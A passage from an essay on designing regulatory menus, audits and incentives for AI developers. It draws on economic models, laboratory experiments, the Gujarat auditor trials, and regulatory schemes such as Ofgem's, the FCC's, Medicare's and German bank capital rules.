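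Vigilant payments work poorly when developers are careless. If companies will be unsafe whatever the auditor does, a good auditor keeps its payment only when it catches both competing companies, which happens 36% of the time. At that rate it expects to lose about 0.57, so it stops investing. Bova and colleagues see some benefit in this, because companies aren't slowed down where society would prefer them to take the risk. They find that a government auditor with the same detection rate would deter more unsafe work but also interfere more where the risk is worth taking. When much of the harm falls on outsiders, as it would in a catastrophe, excessive regulation matters less and the case for a government auditor looks stronger.

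The government must also find what the private auditors missed. It would need fewer deep audits than if it inspected every company itself, but would still need people who can do them.

### Weak standards that lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work on the same product. One builds a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share revenue that rises with its final safety.

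In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies share revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each earns 0.1875. If the regulator requires the second company to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, the first company can add nothing and leave the second to add all 0.49. Safety then falls to 0.49, the first company's profit rises to 0.245, and the second's drops to about 0.005.

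With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and a minimum of 0.38 reduces safety to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard backfires however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Regulating both companies can help them as well as the public. If the first must reach 0.5 and the second must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Without regulation, both would have liked this arrangement, but neither could have trusted the other to do its part.

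A menu that covered only companies selling finished AI products could therefore weaken safety work at the developers of the underlying models, particularly if its lenient track had a low standard. This result depends on customers paying for safety, which gives the model developer a reason to invest in it before regulation. For harms that customers neither notice nor bear, the developer might have invested nothing anyway, so a weak standard would have little investment to reduce.

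### Which models hide effort

| Model | What the regulator cannot see | What someone must be able to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues | How a developer's model performs beyond the test sample | Results of tests from outside |
| Bornstein and colleagues | How much each developer values release and the premium | Compliance on one scale |
| Bova and colleagues | Whether companies work safely, and how good their auditors are | Unsafe behaviour that auditors missed |
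| Laufer and colleagues | Nothing relevant to the rules | Safety of the general model and the finished product |

Only Bova and colleagues treat effort as hidden, as Fallah and Jordan do in their model of safety inspections. The other three assume that a test can measure compliance, although Singh and colleagues allow for sampling error. This assumption removes much of the problem that a menu is meant to solve.

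None of the four models gives developers different private costs of safety effort. The models are useful for designing tests, prizes and auditors' pay, but they don't show that a menu like Fryer's would sort AI companies.

### When developers are few and race each other

Singh and colleagues assume that one developer's result does not depend on what the others do, which is doubtful when a handful of companies compete for the same customers. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a safe company has a 50% chance of winning the market against another safe company, but no chance against an unsafe one that nobody catches. If auditors catch unsafe companies 60% of the time and slow those they catch to half the speed of a safe company, the safe company's chance rises to 40%.

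*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a similar game for two companies. If both always work safely, each earns 59, but a safe company with an unsafe rival earns only 5.4. If an unsafe company has a 60% risk of losing everything, it can expect to earn 48.6 against a safe rival and 27.2 against an unsafe one, so each company does best by copying the other. If the companies can choose only between always being safe and always being unsafe, copying is best at any risk between about 52% and 92%. Below that range both choose to be unsafe, and above it both choose to be safe.

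The same thing can happen with a menu. In the earlier example, a diligent developer gained 17.5 by joining the favourable track. Suppose the work also delays its products, so a rival on the ordinary track takes business worth 30 from it. The diligent developer still gains 17.5 if its rival joins too, but loses 12.5 if the rival doesn't. Two diligent developers might both join, or both stay out because each expects the other to stay out.

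A careless rival stays on the ordinary track, and the diligent developer then does best to stay there too. The menu therefore fails when there is one developer of each type, which is when the regulator most needs it to work. Raising the reward from 40 to 54 would persuade the diligent developer to leave the ordinary track, but the regulator would have to audit 32% of the other track instead of 25% to deter false claims.

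Letting a developer join on condition that its rival joins too might be cheaper. A diligent developer could then accept without risking its market share, and its offer to join would be some evidence of its type even if the rival refused. But a careless developer could make the same offer if it was sure that its rival would refuse, so the regulator shouldn't reward the offer itself.

Some rewards, such as faster approval, are worth less to a company when its rival gets them too. If faster approval is worth 40 to a developer that alone receives it but 15 to each of two, a second diligent developer would lose about 7 by joining the fast track. It would therefore stay on the ordinary track, and the regulator would mistake it for a careless developer. A tax credit would avoid this because its value doesn't depend on how many companies receive it.

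Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two rival firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader may do best to stop and wait. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

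Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A demanding track that required developers to disclose their internal capabilities could therefore reduce racing even if it revealed nothing about their types. But the firms in their model care only about their own profits, so restraint that is enough for them may still leave the public with too much risk.

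Having few developers also makes it easier for them to cooperate against the regulator. In the auction by Bornstein and colleagues, two companies that always faced each other could agree to spend the minimum and share the premiums over time. Random pairing would not prevent this if there were only two companies.

A regulator might instead compare what different developers tell it. *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite, 2023) studies buyers whose purchases can harm one another and who each have private information about conditions affecting them all. A standard method of charging each buyer for the harm it causes others doesn't work directly, so the paper adds an earlier stage in which buyers report their information. Because that information is related, the regulator can check one report against another. AI developers could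 similarly report what they know about the dangers of new systems before choosing tracks, but three companies could easily agree on what to say.

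## Laboratory and field experiments

The models so far assume that developers work out which option pays best and then choose it. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories, mostly on students playing for small sums. Two trials in India tested audits and inspections at factories.

### Do people sort themselves when offered a menu?

For *Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2013) recruited 954 students at the University of Cologne, each of whom played a single round. In the main version, a seller could offer a buyer a better good, A, a worse good, B, or a choice of the two. Half the buyers valued A at 100 units (€12) and B at 40, and the other half valued A at 40 and B at 30. Buyers knew their own values, but sellers knew only that the two types of buyer were equally likely.

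In theory, the seller should offer A at 90 and B at 30. A high-value buyer gains 10 from either good and is assumed to take A, while a low-value buyer takes B and breaks even. The seller earns 60 on average, compared with 50 from offering only A at 100, or 40 from offering only A at 40.

Of the 104 sellers, 74 offered a menu, and 66 of those menus gave both types of buyer a reason to choose the good meant for them. In another version, low-value buyers valued A at 70, so a seller did best to offer A alone at 70. Only 37% of sellers offered a menu in that version.

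Buyers sorted themselves fairly well when they had a menu. Of the 35 high-value buyers, 28 chose A, and 25 of the 39 low-value buyers chose B. An outsider who inferred each buyer's type from that choice would have been correct for 90% of those who bought A and 78% of those who bought B. Most of the other low-value buyers bought nothing, although some of them would have gained by buying.

The experiment also supports the prediction that hidden information mainly reduces what the low type supplies or receives. When sellers did not know the buyer's type, trade with low-value buyers produced an average total gain of 19, compared with 28 when they did. For high-value buyers, the gains were almost the same, at 87 and 85.

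However, sellers charged much less than theory predicts. Their menus priced A at 58 and B at 23 on average, and sellers overall earned about 30 each instead of 60. To find out whether the sellers had miscalculated, Hoppe and Schmitz repeated the experiment with computers that always bought whatever paid them best. About as many sellers offered menus as before, but 46% of those menus were close to the theoretical optimum, compared with one of the 74 menus offered to people. Most sellers had apparently cut their prices because they expected people to refuse a bad deal.

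A regulator may also need to leave developers more profit than the theoretical minimum. In the two-track menu described earlier, a careless developer only breaks even on the lenient track, and a diligent one does equally well on both. Buyers in the experiment typically departed from the theory when they had little to lose, so a menu with such thin margins would probably misclassify some developers. Companies with lawyers and accountants should make fewer mistakes than students, though, and seem less likely to refuse a profitable offer out of resentment.

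The experiment did not test whether people cheat, because a buyer who chose B received B. The sellers also knew exactly how much each type valued each good, which an AI regulator would not know.

### Signals compared with menus

*Job-market signaling and screening* (Kübler, Müller and Normann, 2008) turned Spence's education example into a game for 126 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London. An able worker was worth 50 to an employer and a less able one 10. Education cost the able worker 9 and the less able one 45, and didn't make either more productive. In the signal sessions, workers chose whether to get an education before employers bid for them. In the menu sessions, employers first offered one wage for workers with an education and another for those without. Two or three employers competed for each worker. Participants played 48 rounds, changing partners every round and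 sometimes switching roles.

Theory predicts that in the menu sessions only able workers will get an education, and that employers will pay educated workers 50 and the others 10. The same can happen with signals, but it is also possible that nobody gets an education and everyone earns 30.

Kübler and colleagues found that menus separated workers less often than signals did, although the menus should have worked at least as well. They classified 53–54% of outcomes in the last six or eight rounds as separating with signals, and 39–43% with menus.

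That classification depends on wages as well as choices. A less able worker without an education counted as separated only if he earned less than 20, and employers in the menu sessions tended to pay such workers more. A regulator would care more about what a choice reveals, so the table gives the share of each type that got an education in the last rounds and what an employer could have inferred if the two types were equally common.

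| | Able workers with an education | Less able workers with an education | Chance that a worker with an education is able | Chance that a worker without one is able |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signals, two employers | 65% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| Signals, three employers | 83% | 8% | 91% | 16% |
| Menus, two employers | 92% | 15% | 86% | 9% |
| Menus, three employers | 62% | 0% | 100% | 28% |

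Neither signals nor menus are clearly better on this measure, and Kübler and colleagues found no significant difference in how often workers got an education. Even their own count over all 48 rounds slightly favours menus with three employers, by 41% to 38%. The experiment therefore gives an AI regulator little reason to prefer signals to a menu.

Both methods took time to work. At first, educated workers earned at most 6.3 extra on average, less than the 9 that an education cost an able worker. By the last rounds, the extra pay was between 16 and 21, still far below the predicted 40. AI developers and regulators would not have 48 rounds to learn, and a developer that sends a costly signal before regulators have learned to reward it could lose money for years.

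### Audits that depend on how others behave

A regulator with few auditors can compare similar firms and audit those that look worst. *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) develops two such schemes and tests them in a laboratory. The comparison uses either what firms disclose or imperfect signals of how hard they try to comply. In that experiment, people reported more truthfully under these schemes than under random audits, according to a summary in *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* by Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), who ran a similar experiment.

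Cason and colleagues put 120 students at Purdue University into groups of five for 25 rounds. Each student chose an output of up to 40 units, which earned the student money but harmed the group, and then paid 0.70 for every unit reported to a computerised regulator. The regulator audited two students in each group, learned their true output, and fined them if they had reported too little. In half the groups, it picked the two at random. In the others, it estimated each student's output, with an error of up to 17 units, and audited the two whose reports fell furthest below the estimate.

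Under random audits, hiding another unit increases the fine but not the chance of an audit. In the competition, it also raises that chance, by about 3 percentage points if everyone else hides the same amount. Theory therefore predicts that students will hide 21 units under random audits and 8.9 in the competition. They hid about 15 under random audits and 4 in the competition. Students in the competition also produced less, which the theory had not predicted. Their groups achieved 77% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 61% under random audits.

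The competition made students' lies smaller but did not significantly reduce how many students lied. In both versions, roughly 70–90% of students reported too little in a typical round. An AI regulator might accept small shortfalls in safety effort, but if it held each developer to a fixed pass-or-fail standard, most might still fail.

Audits in the competition uncovered 5.7 hidden units on average, compared with 15.0 under random audits. A regulator that judged the methods by how much wrongdoing they uncovered would therefore have chosen random audits, the worse method.

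Students who faced random audits became less honest with experience. The share who hid everything they could rose from under 9% in the first five rounds to over 35% in the last five. Hiding everything earned them less than a third of what they could have made by hiding the most profitable amount. They were also more likely to hide everything right after an audit, as if they thought the regulator would not pick them twice in a row. A regulator that audits AI developers at random should make clear that an audit this year does not reduce the chance of one next year.

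Half the groups saw photographs of their members and learned the true output of those the regulator audited. This publicity did not significantly reduce output or make reports more honest. Companies may respond differently, because they can lose customers if they get a bad reputation.

### When the regulator has no estimate of its own

Competitive audits work less well when the regulator knows only what firms report. *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (2025) tested this on 200 participants, mostly students, in Brno, Czechia. Each received a random income of up to 200 korunas per round and chose how much to declare for a 60% tax. In the random version, everyone faced a 40% chance of an audit. In one competitive version, the chance was higher for people who declared less than the rest of their group. In the other, it was higher for people who hid more income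 than the rest, as if the authority had a rough but unbiased estimate of their incomes.

People declared more income in both competitions than under random audits, and they declared the most when the authority had the estimate. Without the estimate, poorer participants faced more audits because an honest declaration of a low income looked suspicious. In that case, the increase in the authority's revenue was small and not statistically significant.

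An AI regulator would have the reverse problem, since developers gain by overstating their safety effort. If it audited the developers that claimed the most effort, it would often audit those that made the most, so it would need its own estimate of each developer's effort. The results from Purdue suggest that the estimate could be rough, but it must not consistently overrate some developers, such as large companies with well-staffed compliance departments.

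Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2021), in *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation*, also found more truthful reports with competitive audits in an experiment with 131 people. The Purdue experiment's groups of five had about as many members as there are leading AI developers, but the students interacted anonymously, which made collusion harder for them than it would be for a few AI companies.

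A regulator can also target a firm because of its record, as in Harrington's model of strict and light inspection groups. When Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, people's compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. In the earlier example of a developer tempted to slack for a year, the threat of removal from the favourable track outweighed the gain from slacking by only 8.6 to 8. If companies also respond gradually to incentives, that margin is too small, and removal should last more than three years.

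### Who pays the auditor: a trial in Gujarat

In these laboratory experiments, a computer carried out the audits, which removed the reason to lie that auditors have when a company chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator and which covered 473 factories.

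About half the factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The others had randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories.

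These results show how much the detection rate d can depend on an auditor's incentives. Even if every violation reported under the old system was real, the auditors exposed only 7 of every 59 factories above the limit, so d was about 0.12. With the reward of 40 and penalty of 160 used earlier, the audit rate needed to deter shirking would be 40 / (0.12 × 200), or 167%, so even auditing every developer every year would not be enough. If the new system removed four-fifths of those false passes, d would rise to about 0.82, and a regulator could again audit one developer in four.

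The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. Audits of AI developers are also harder to check than audits of chimneys, because a second team can repeat a measurement but may reasonably disagree about whether a company tried hard enough. Even so, this seems the most useful experimental result for AI, since an auditor that relies on a developer for its next contract has the same reason to be lenient.

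### Why extra inspections achieved little

In a second trial, the Gujarat regulator used its own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of 960 factories for more frequent inspections. Inspectors visited those factories roughly twice as often as the rest and cited them for more violations, but the factories' average pollution did not fall significantly.

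The main reason seems to be that the extra visits went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half the factories less than once a year, but might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest. It also reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters and more factories whose violations were too small to be punished seriously. In the notation used here, the trial raised p for many firms whose F was close to zero.

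Duflo and colleagues used the trial's results to build a mathematical model of how the regulator chooses which factories to inspect. They estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate is less certain than the trial's direct results because it depends on the model. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, so better monitoring would make its inspections more effective.

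Random audits could still be useful for an AI menu. A new AI regulator would oversee only a few developers and have hardly any past results to guide its choice of whom to audit, and choosing at random would stop it from sparing a favoured company. It could reserve some audits for cases where it has reason for suspicion, such as a warning from a developer's employee. But the Gujarat trial suggests that more audits will achieve little if developers expect no serious penalty for failing one, however the regulator chooses whom to audit.

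### Testing choice and audits together

Hoppe and Schmitz let people choose from a menu but did not audit them. The audit experiments and the Gujarat trials assigned people or factories to a form of oversight rather than letting them choose. None of these studies tested whether careless firms avoid a demanding track because they expect an audit to expose them, and a menu for AI developers relies on that behavior.

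A laboratory experiment could assign participants a high or low cost of effort, let them choose a track, and then audit some of those who chose the demanding one. A trial with real companies would also need audits on the ordinary track, or nobody could tell whether companies on that track made less effort.

There are too few leading AI developers for a convincing trial. Suppose three of six developers chose the demanding track, and audits found that they were the three most diligent. That would happen one time in 20 even if their choices had nothing to do with diligence. A regulator could first try a menu on the much larger number of companies that adapt AI models for particular uses. But those companies have different costs and can cause different harms, so the menu might sort them by diligence but fail to sort the leading developers.

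## Menus and voluntary programmes in other industries

Regulators of energy, telephones, hospitals and banks have let firms choose between sets of rules. Unlike the students in most of the experiments, these firms had large sums at stake, and in several cases we know what they chose and what they did afterwards.

### Ofgem's payments for honest forecasts

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, decides every few years how much gas and electricity network companies may spend and how much they may charge customers. Like the monopolies in the classic models, the companies gain by overstating their costs. In the price controls that began in 2013, Ofgem used a menu called the information quality incentive, of the kind Laffont and Tirole proposed, to try to get honest forecasts.

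Ofgem estimated what a company needed to spend, set here at 100. The company's own forecast then determined a fixed payment and its share of any saving or overspend. A company that forecast 100 received 2.5 and had a 50% share. A company that forecast 120 received 2.0 and had a 45% share. The table gives part of the results for transmission companies, from Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), with the best result in each row in bold.

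| Actual spending | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 | Forecast 140 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | **2.50** | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| 110 | −2.50 | **−2.38** | −2.50 | −2.88 | −3.50 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | **−7.00** | −7.13 | −7.50 |
| 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | **−11.38** | −11.50 |
| 140 | −17.50 | −16.63 | −16.00 | −15.63 | **−15.50** |

A company that spends 120 does best by forecasting 120. It bears 45% of the overspend of 20, which comes to 9, and receives 2, so it loses 7. If it had forecast 100, it would have lost 7.5.

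A company always earns the most by forecasting honestly, but a wrong forecast loses it little. With these numbers, the loss is the square of the forecast error, divided by 800, so a company that spends 100 and forecasts 110 loses about 0.12. In a similar example from Ofgem for gas distribution, a company that spent £85 million lost only £0.3 million by forecasting £105 million.

Ofgem found that the forecasts were between 1% and 23% higher than what companies later expected to spend, depending on the group of companies. According to Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018), companies had overestimated their spending in successive price controls, although accurate forecasts would have earned them more from the incentive. Some of the gap may be genuine efficiency, as Ofgem accepts, because the scheme also paid companies to cut costs after they had made their forecasts.

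A less innocent explanation is that companies may exaggerate their forecasts to raise Ofgem's own estimate. In the table, an honest forecast earns the most only if it has no effect on that estimate. Suppose a company expects to spend 100, and Ofgem would also estimate 100 if the company's forecast didn't influence it. If the company forecasts 110 and this persuades Ofgem to raise its estimate to 105, the company's profit doubles from 2.5 to about 5.0. The exaggeration would increase its profit even if Ofgem raised its estimate by only a quarter of a point.

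In its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), Ofgem explains that it dropped the scheme mainly because its view of costs has to be independent of the company's, and it could not assume this for gas distribution or for gas and electricity transmission. An AI regulator that learned mainly from developers what testing and monitoring ought to cost would have the same problem.

Ofgem also thought that companies often misunderstood the scheme. One rule set a company's spending allowance at 75% of Ofgem's estimate plus 25% of the company's forecast, which looked like a reward for high forecasts. Ofgem adjusted the fixed payments to cancel this effect, so the rule made the scheme harder to follow without changing anyone's profit. Some respondents said the incentive would have worked better if companies had seen the detailed design before they submitted their plans. That complaint seems fair,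 because companies can hardly respond to a menu they have not seen. However, Ofgem did not believe that publishing it earlier would have solved its main problem.

Nearly all the network companies wanted to keep the incentive, while other respondents thought its rewards had been too generous. British Gas, which pays to use the networks, had already appealed against an adjustment that Ofgem made to the upfront rewards and penalties. The competition authority partly agreed, and Oxera's *Electricity distribution* puts the resulting cut in the distributors' revenue at about £105 million, or less than 0.4%.

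In place of the menu, Ofgem lets companies keep a larger share of savings where it can estimate costs without relying on their forecasts. It also rewards companies for good business plans and penalises them for poor ones. Under an early proposal, a plan more than 4% above Ofgem's estimate would have counted as poor and incurred a penalty. One company pointed out that a firm already expecting to exceed the 4% threshold would lose nothing more by inflating its plan heavily.

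The new scheme has not made companies ask for much less. Oxera (2025) reports that six of eight companies earned a reward for their plans in the latest round, but Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending companies requested, compared with 84% in the round before. The rewards and penalties were also small, changing the return on shareholders' capital by at most 0.118 percentage points.

Ofgem also rewarded good plans through fast-tracking, which gave the best companies an early settlement and extra money. It ended early settlements in gas and in electricity transmission, partly because there were too few independent companies to compete for them. One company owned over 70% of the electricity transmission sector by value, and gas transmission had only one company. Electricity transmission companies also did such different work that Ofgem could not easily judge one company's plan against another's.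 A regulator overseeing a handful of AI developers would face both difficulties.

### Telephone companies and the price cap

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used a similar menu in the 1990s. It capped what large local telephone companies could charge long-distance carriers for access to their networks. Each year the cap changed by inflation minus a percentage called the X-factor. In its 1997 news release, the FCC described the X-factor as mainly the amount by which it expected the telephone companies' productivity growth to exceed that of the whole economy.

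Under interim rules adopted in 1995, a company could choose an X-factor of 4.0% or 4.7% and share high profits with its customers, or an X-factor of 5.3% and keep all its profits. To see how this could separate companies, suppose a company has revenue of $1,000 million. If it chooses 4.0%, it must give up half of any profit above a threshold. If it chooses 5.3%, it keeps all its profit, but its revenue is $13 million lower in the first year.

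- A company that expects $40 million of profit above the threshold at 4.0% would keep $20 million of it. At 5.3% it would keep $27 million, so it chooses 5.3%.
- A company that expects $20 million would keep $10 million at 4.0% and only $7 million at 5.3%, so it chooses 4.0%.

The FCC's actual sharing rules were more complicated but followed the same principle. The FCC's *Common carrier services*, a notice about a different group of telephone companies, asks for comments on a similar arrangement, in which a company with a less demanding X-factor would keep less of its extra profit.

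Most of the large regional companies appear to have chosen 5.3%. If so, the FCC could learn from their choices that 5.3% was easy to meet, but little about which companies were more efficient. In 1997 the FCC replaced the options with a single X-factor of 6.5% and ended profit sharing, although it kept a safeguard for companies whose profits fell too low.

The FCC had already concluded in 1995 that profit sharing weakened the incentive to cut costs. It also recognised that sharing was useful when a company's productivity differed a lot from the average, which is the situation menus are designed for. By using a single X-factor, the FCC gave up the protection that sharing offered in order to strengthen the incentive.

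A company that accepted the hardest option in 1995 faced a harder one two years later, much as the ratchet effect predicts. But the FCC raised the X-factor for every company, so no company could have avoided the increase by choosing an easier option. This lends some support to the rule suggested earlier, which would let an AI regulator tighten standards only for all developers at once.

### Hospitals that could leave a payment scheme

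Both of these schemes let companies choose from the start, so it is hard to know how they would have behaved under the terms they rejected. Medicare, the US public health insurer for elderly and disabled people, provides better evidence because it required hospitals to take part in a new payment scheme before giving some of them a choice.

Medicare normally pays separately for each service a patient receives. In April 2016, it started a scheme for hip and knee replacements that set one price for the operation and the following 90 days of care. A hospital kept the difference if the care cost less than this price, and could owe Medicare money if it cost more. Medicare randomly assigned 67 metropolitan areas to the scheme, with 104 others for comparison.

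After almost two years, Medicare made the scheme voluntary in the 33 areas with the lowest past spending. Tom Price, who as a congressman had led 179 members of Congress in objecting to compulsory participation, pushed for the change as health secretary. Of the 279 hospitals that could leave, 73 stayed.

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, distinguish two reasons for staying, which they call "selection on levels" and "selection on slopes". Suppose the price is $25,000. In selection on levels, a hospital whose patients already cost $23,000 can stay, change nothing and gain $2,000 at Medicare's expense. In selection on slopes, a hospital whose patients cost $25,500 might be able to save $1,000 per patient by spending $300 on better planning. It would gain $200, and Medicare would pay $500 less than before.

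The hospitals' records from before and during the compulsory period show how much each reason mattered.

| | Hospitals that stayed | Hospitals that left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost per patient before the scheme | $26,146 | $27,776 |
| Reduction in cost during the compulsory period | $791 | $665 |
| Reduction in the cost of nursing homes and similar care | $518 | $176 |
| Quality score (out of 18) | 13.1 | 10.6 |

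The hospitals that stayed had been about $1,600 cheaper from the beginning. They also saved slightly more under the scheme, but the difference in total savings could easily be due to chance, and the difference in savings on nursing homes and similar care is borderline statistically significant. Einav and colleagues conclude that a hospital's choice depended mainly on its usual costs relative to the price it was offered, and much less on its ability to save. *Inducing Participation and Performance Using Financial Incentives*, which examines a voluntary Medicare reform for hospital surgery, also finds that hospitals were more likely to join if the payment formula predicted a larger gain for them.

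Einav and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate that Medicare would have spent $25,517 per patient without the scheme, $23,659 if every hospital had to take part, and $25,055 if hospitals could choose. The voluntary version therefore saved about $460 per patient, but cost $1,396 more than the compulsory one.

That comparison may make the voluntary scheme look worse than it was. Medicare had set its prices almost $2,000 below what it would otherwise have paid, so much of the compulsory scheme's saving came from underpaying hospitals rather than making them more efficient. Some hospitals may also have left because the scheme imposed costs on them that do not appear in Medicare's records. Einav and colleagues find that the voluntary scheme does much better if those costs were real.

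Selection on levels is useful to an AI regulator that mainly wants to know which developers are diligent, because developers join when they already do the work. The hospitals' choices likewise revealed something about them, including their quality. But a regulator that wants developers to make more effort would waste money on those that already met the standard.

Hospitals' choices to stay or leave did not reveal very much about their costs. If costs in each group followed a bell curve with the spread that Einav and colleagues report, there would be only about a 59% chance that a randomly chosen hospital that stayed had lower costs than a randomly chosen one that left. A hospital may also have low costs because it treats healthier patients. Likewise, a developer might find a safety standard easy to meet because its models can do little harm, in which case choosing the demanding track would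 be weak evidence of diligence.

Einav and colleagues considered studying a fuller menu, in which hospitals could trade a higher price for a smaller share of the savings. They decided setting a better price for each hospital was more promising, because hospitals differed far more in their usual costs than in how much they could save. But even that is difficult because the hospital characteristics in their model explain less than a third of the differences in usual costs.

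Medicare's sequence is worth copying. An AI regulator could audit every leading developer once before opening a menu, then see whether the diligent ones chose the demanding track. There are too few developers for a statistical test, but the regulator would at least learn whether a developer that had done badly in the audit still claimed to be diligent.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Medicare could see what hospitals' patients cost, but banking regulators tried a menu in which much of the evidence came from the firms. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Under rules Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could accept standard capital requirements or use its own models to estimate how risky each loan was. If the estimated risk was low, the bank could hold less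 capital.

According to a summary of the research published by the Cato Institute, supervisors certified the banks' own models one loan portfolio at a time, and delayed approval until they felt comfortable that each model was reliable. Banks nevertheless reported much lower risk for the portfolios that had moved to these models.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) checked these reports against data on individual German loans. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain, which is hard to explain as honest error. In the working-paper version, they estimated that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted.

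An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* adds that loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, although the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so their lending staff seem to have recognised risks that the official estimates left out.

A supervisor watching one small portfolio would have struggled to notice the gap. Among 200 loans, it amounts to one or two extra defaults, which could be bad luck. The researchers could see the pattern because they had data on many loans and their eventual outcomes. The banks, meanwhile, benefited from lower capital requirements as soon as supervisors approved a model.

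Banks' choice between the two sets of rules also revealed little about which banks were careful. Behn and colleagues found that large banks gained from the reform at the expense of smaller ones, probably in part because a large bank can spread the cost of building a model over more loans. A track that lets AI developers earn lighter rules through their own safety tests could attract large companies for the same reason. Approving a developer's test methods in advance would not be enough if the developer still chose which results to submit, and for catastrophes there would be no record comparable to loan defaults to expose selective reporting later.

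### Voluntary safety and environmental schemes

Other schemes reward firms for promising to do more than the law requires, or for admitting that they have broken it. The table describes four from the United States, two of them run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| Scheme | What a firm did to join | Reward | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care (chemical industry, from 1988) | Adopted the trade association's codes of conduct | Association membership and a better reputation | None required in the early years |
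| Performance Track (EPA, 2000–2009) | Set environmental goals and showed a good legal record | Public recognition and fewer routine inspections | Visits to some members, which otherwise reported their own results |
| Voluntary Protection Programs (workplace safety agency, from 1982) | Showed a low injury rate and a good safety system | Recognition and no routine inspections | An inspection of several days before entry, repeated every few years |
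| Audit Policy (EPA, from 1995) | Found, reported and corrected its own violation | Lower fines | The EPA's ordinary inspections |

Responsible Care was the American chemical industry's response to the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. If anything, members were dirtier than comparable companies when they joined, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

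Joining was weak evidence that a company followed the codes, because it could adopt them and then ignore them without outsiders finding out. The companies with the worst reputations also had the most to gain by joining. The trade association later required outside certification, but the early results suggest that safety pledges AI companies make through an industry body may be similarly unreliable.

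The EPA presented members of Performance Track as environmental leaders. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) found that members differed from non-members most clearly in their willingness to deal with the government and local communities, and that the EPA could not show they were the best performers. In 2007 the agency's inspector general examined 30 members and found that only two had met all their environmental commitments. Some lagged behind their industries on legal compliance or toxic releases. The EPA closed the programme in 2009.

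The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety agency, checks applicants to its Voluntary Protection Programs much more thoroughly. Members should be safer than average when they join, because OSHA inspects them and normally requires an injury rate below their industry's average, but this does not show that membership makes them safer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, criticised OSHA for not assessing the programmes' effect. It also found that some sites had remained members after fatal accidents or with injury rates above their industry's average. So even if an entry inspection identifies good firms, the list of members can be misleading a few years later. The injury rates also come from employers' own records, so a site can look safer by recording fewer injuries.

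Performance Track and the Voluntary Protection Programs both reward members with fewer inspections, which is almost the opposite of what audit theory recommends. In the earlier example, a reward of 40 and a penalty of 160 required audits of one developer in four. If the regulator cut this to one in twenty as a further reward, a developer that joined and skipped the work would expect to lose only 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8, and would still collect the reward of 40. Relief from inspections is also worth most to a firm with something to hide. An AI regulator should offer some other reward, or at least inspect developers thoroughly before it reduces their inspections.

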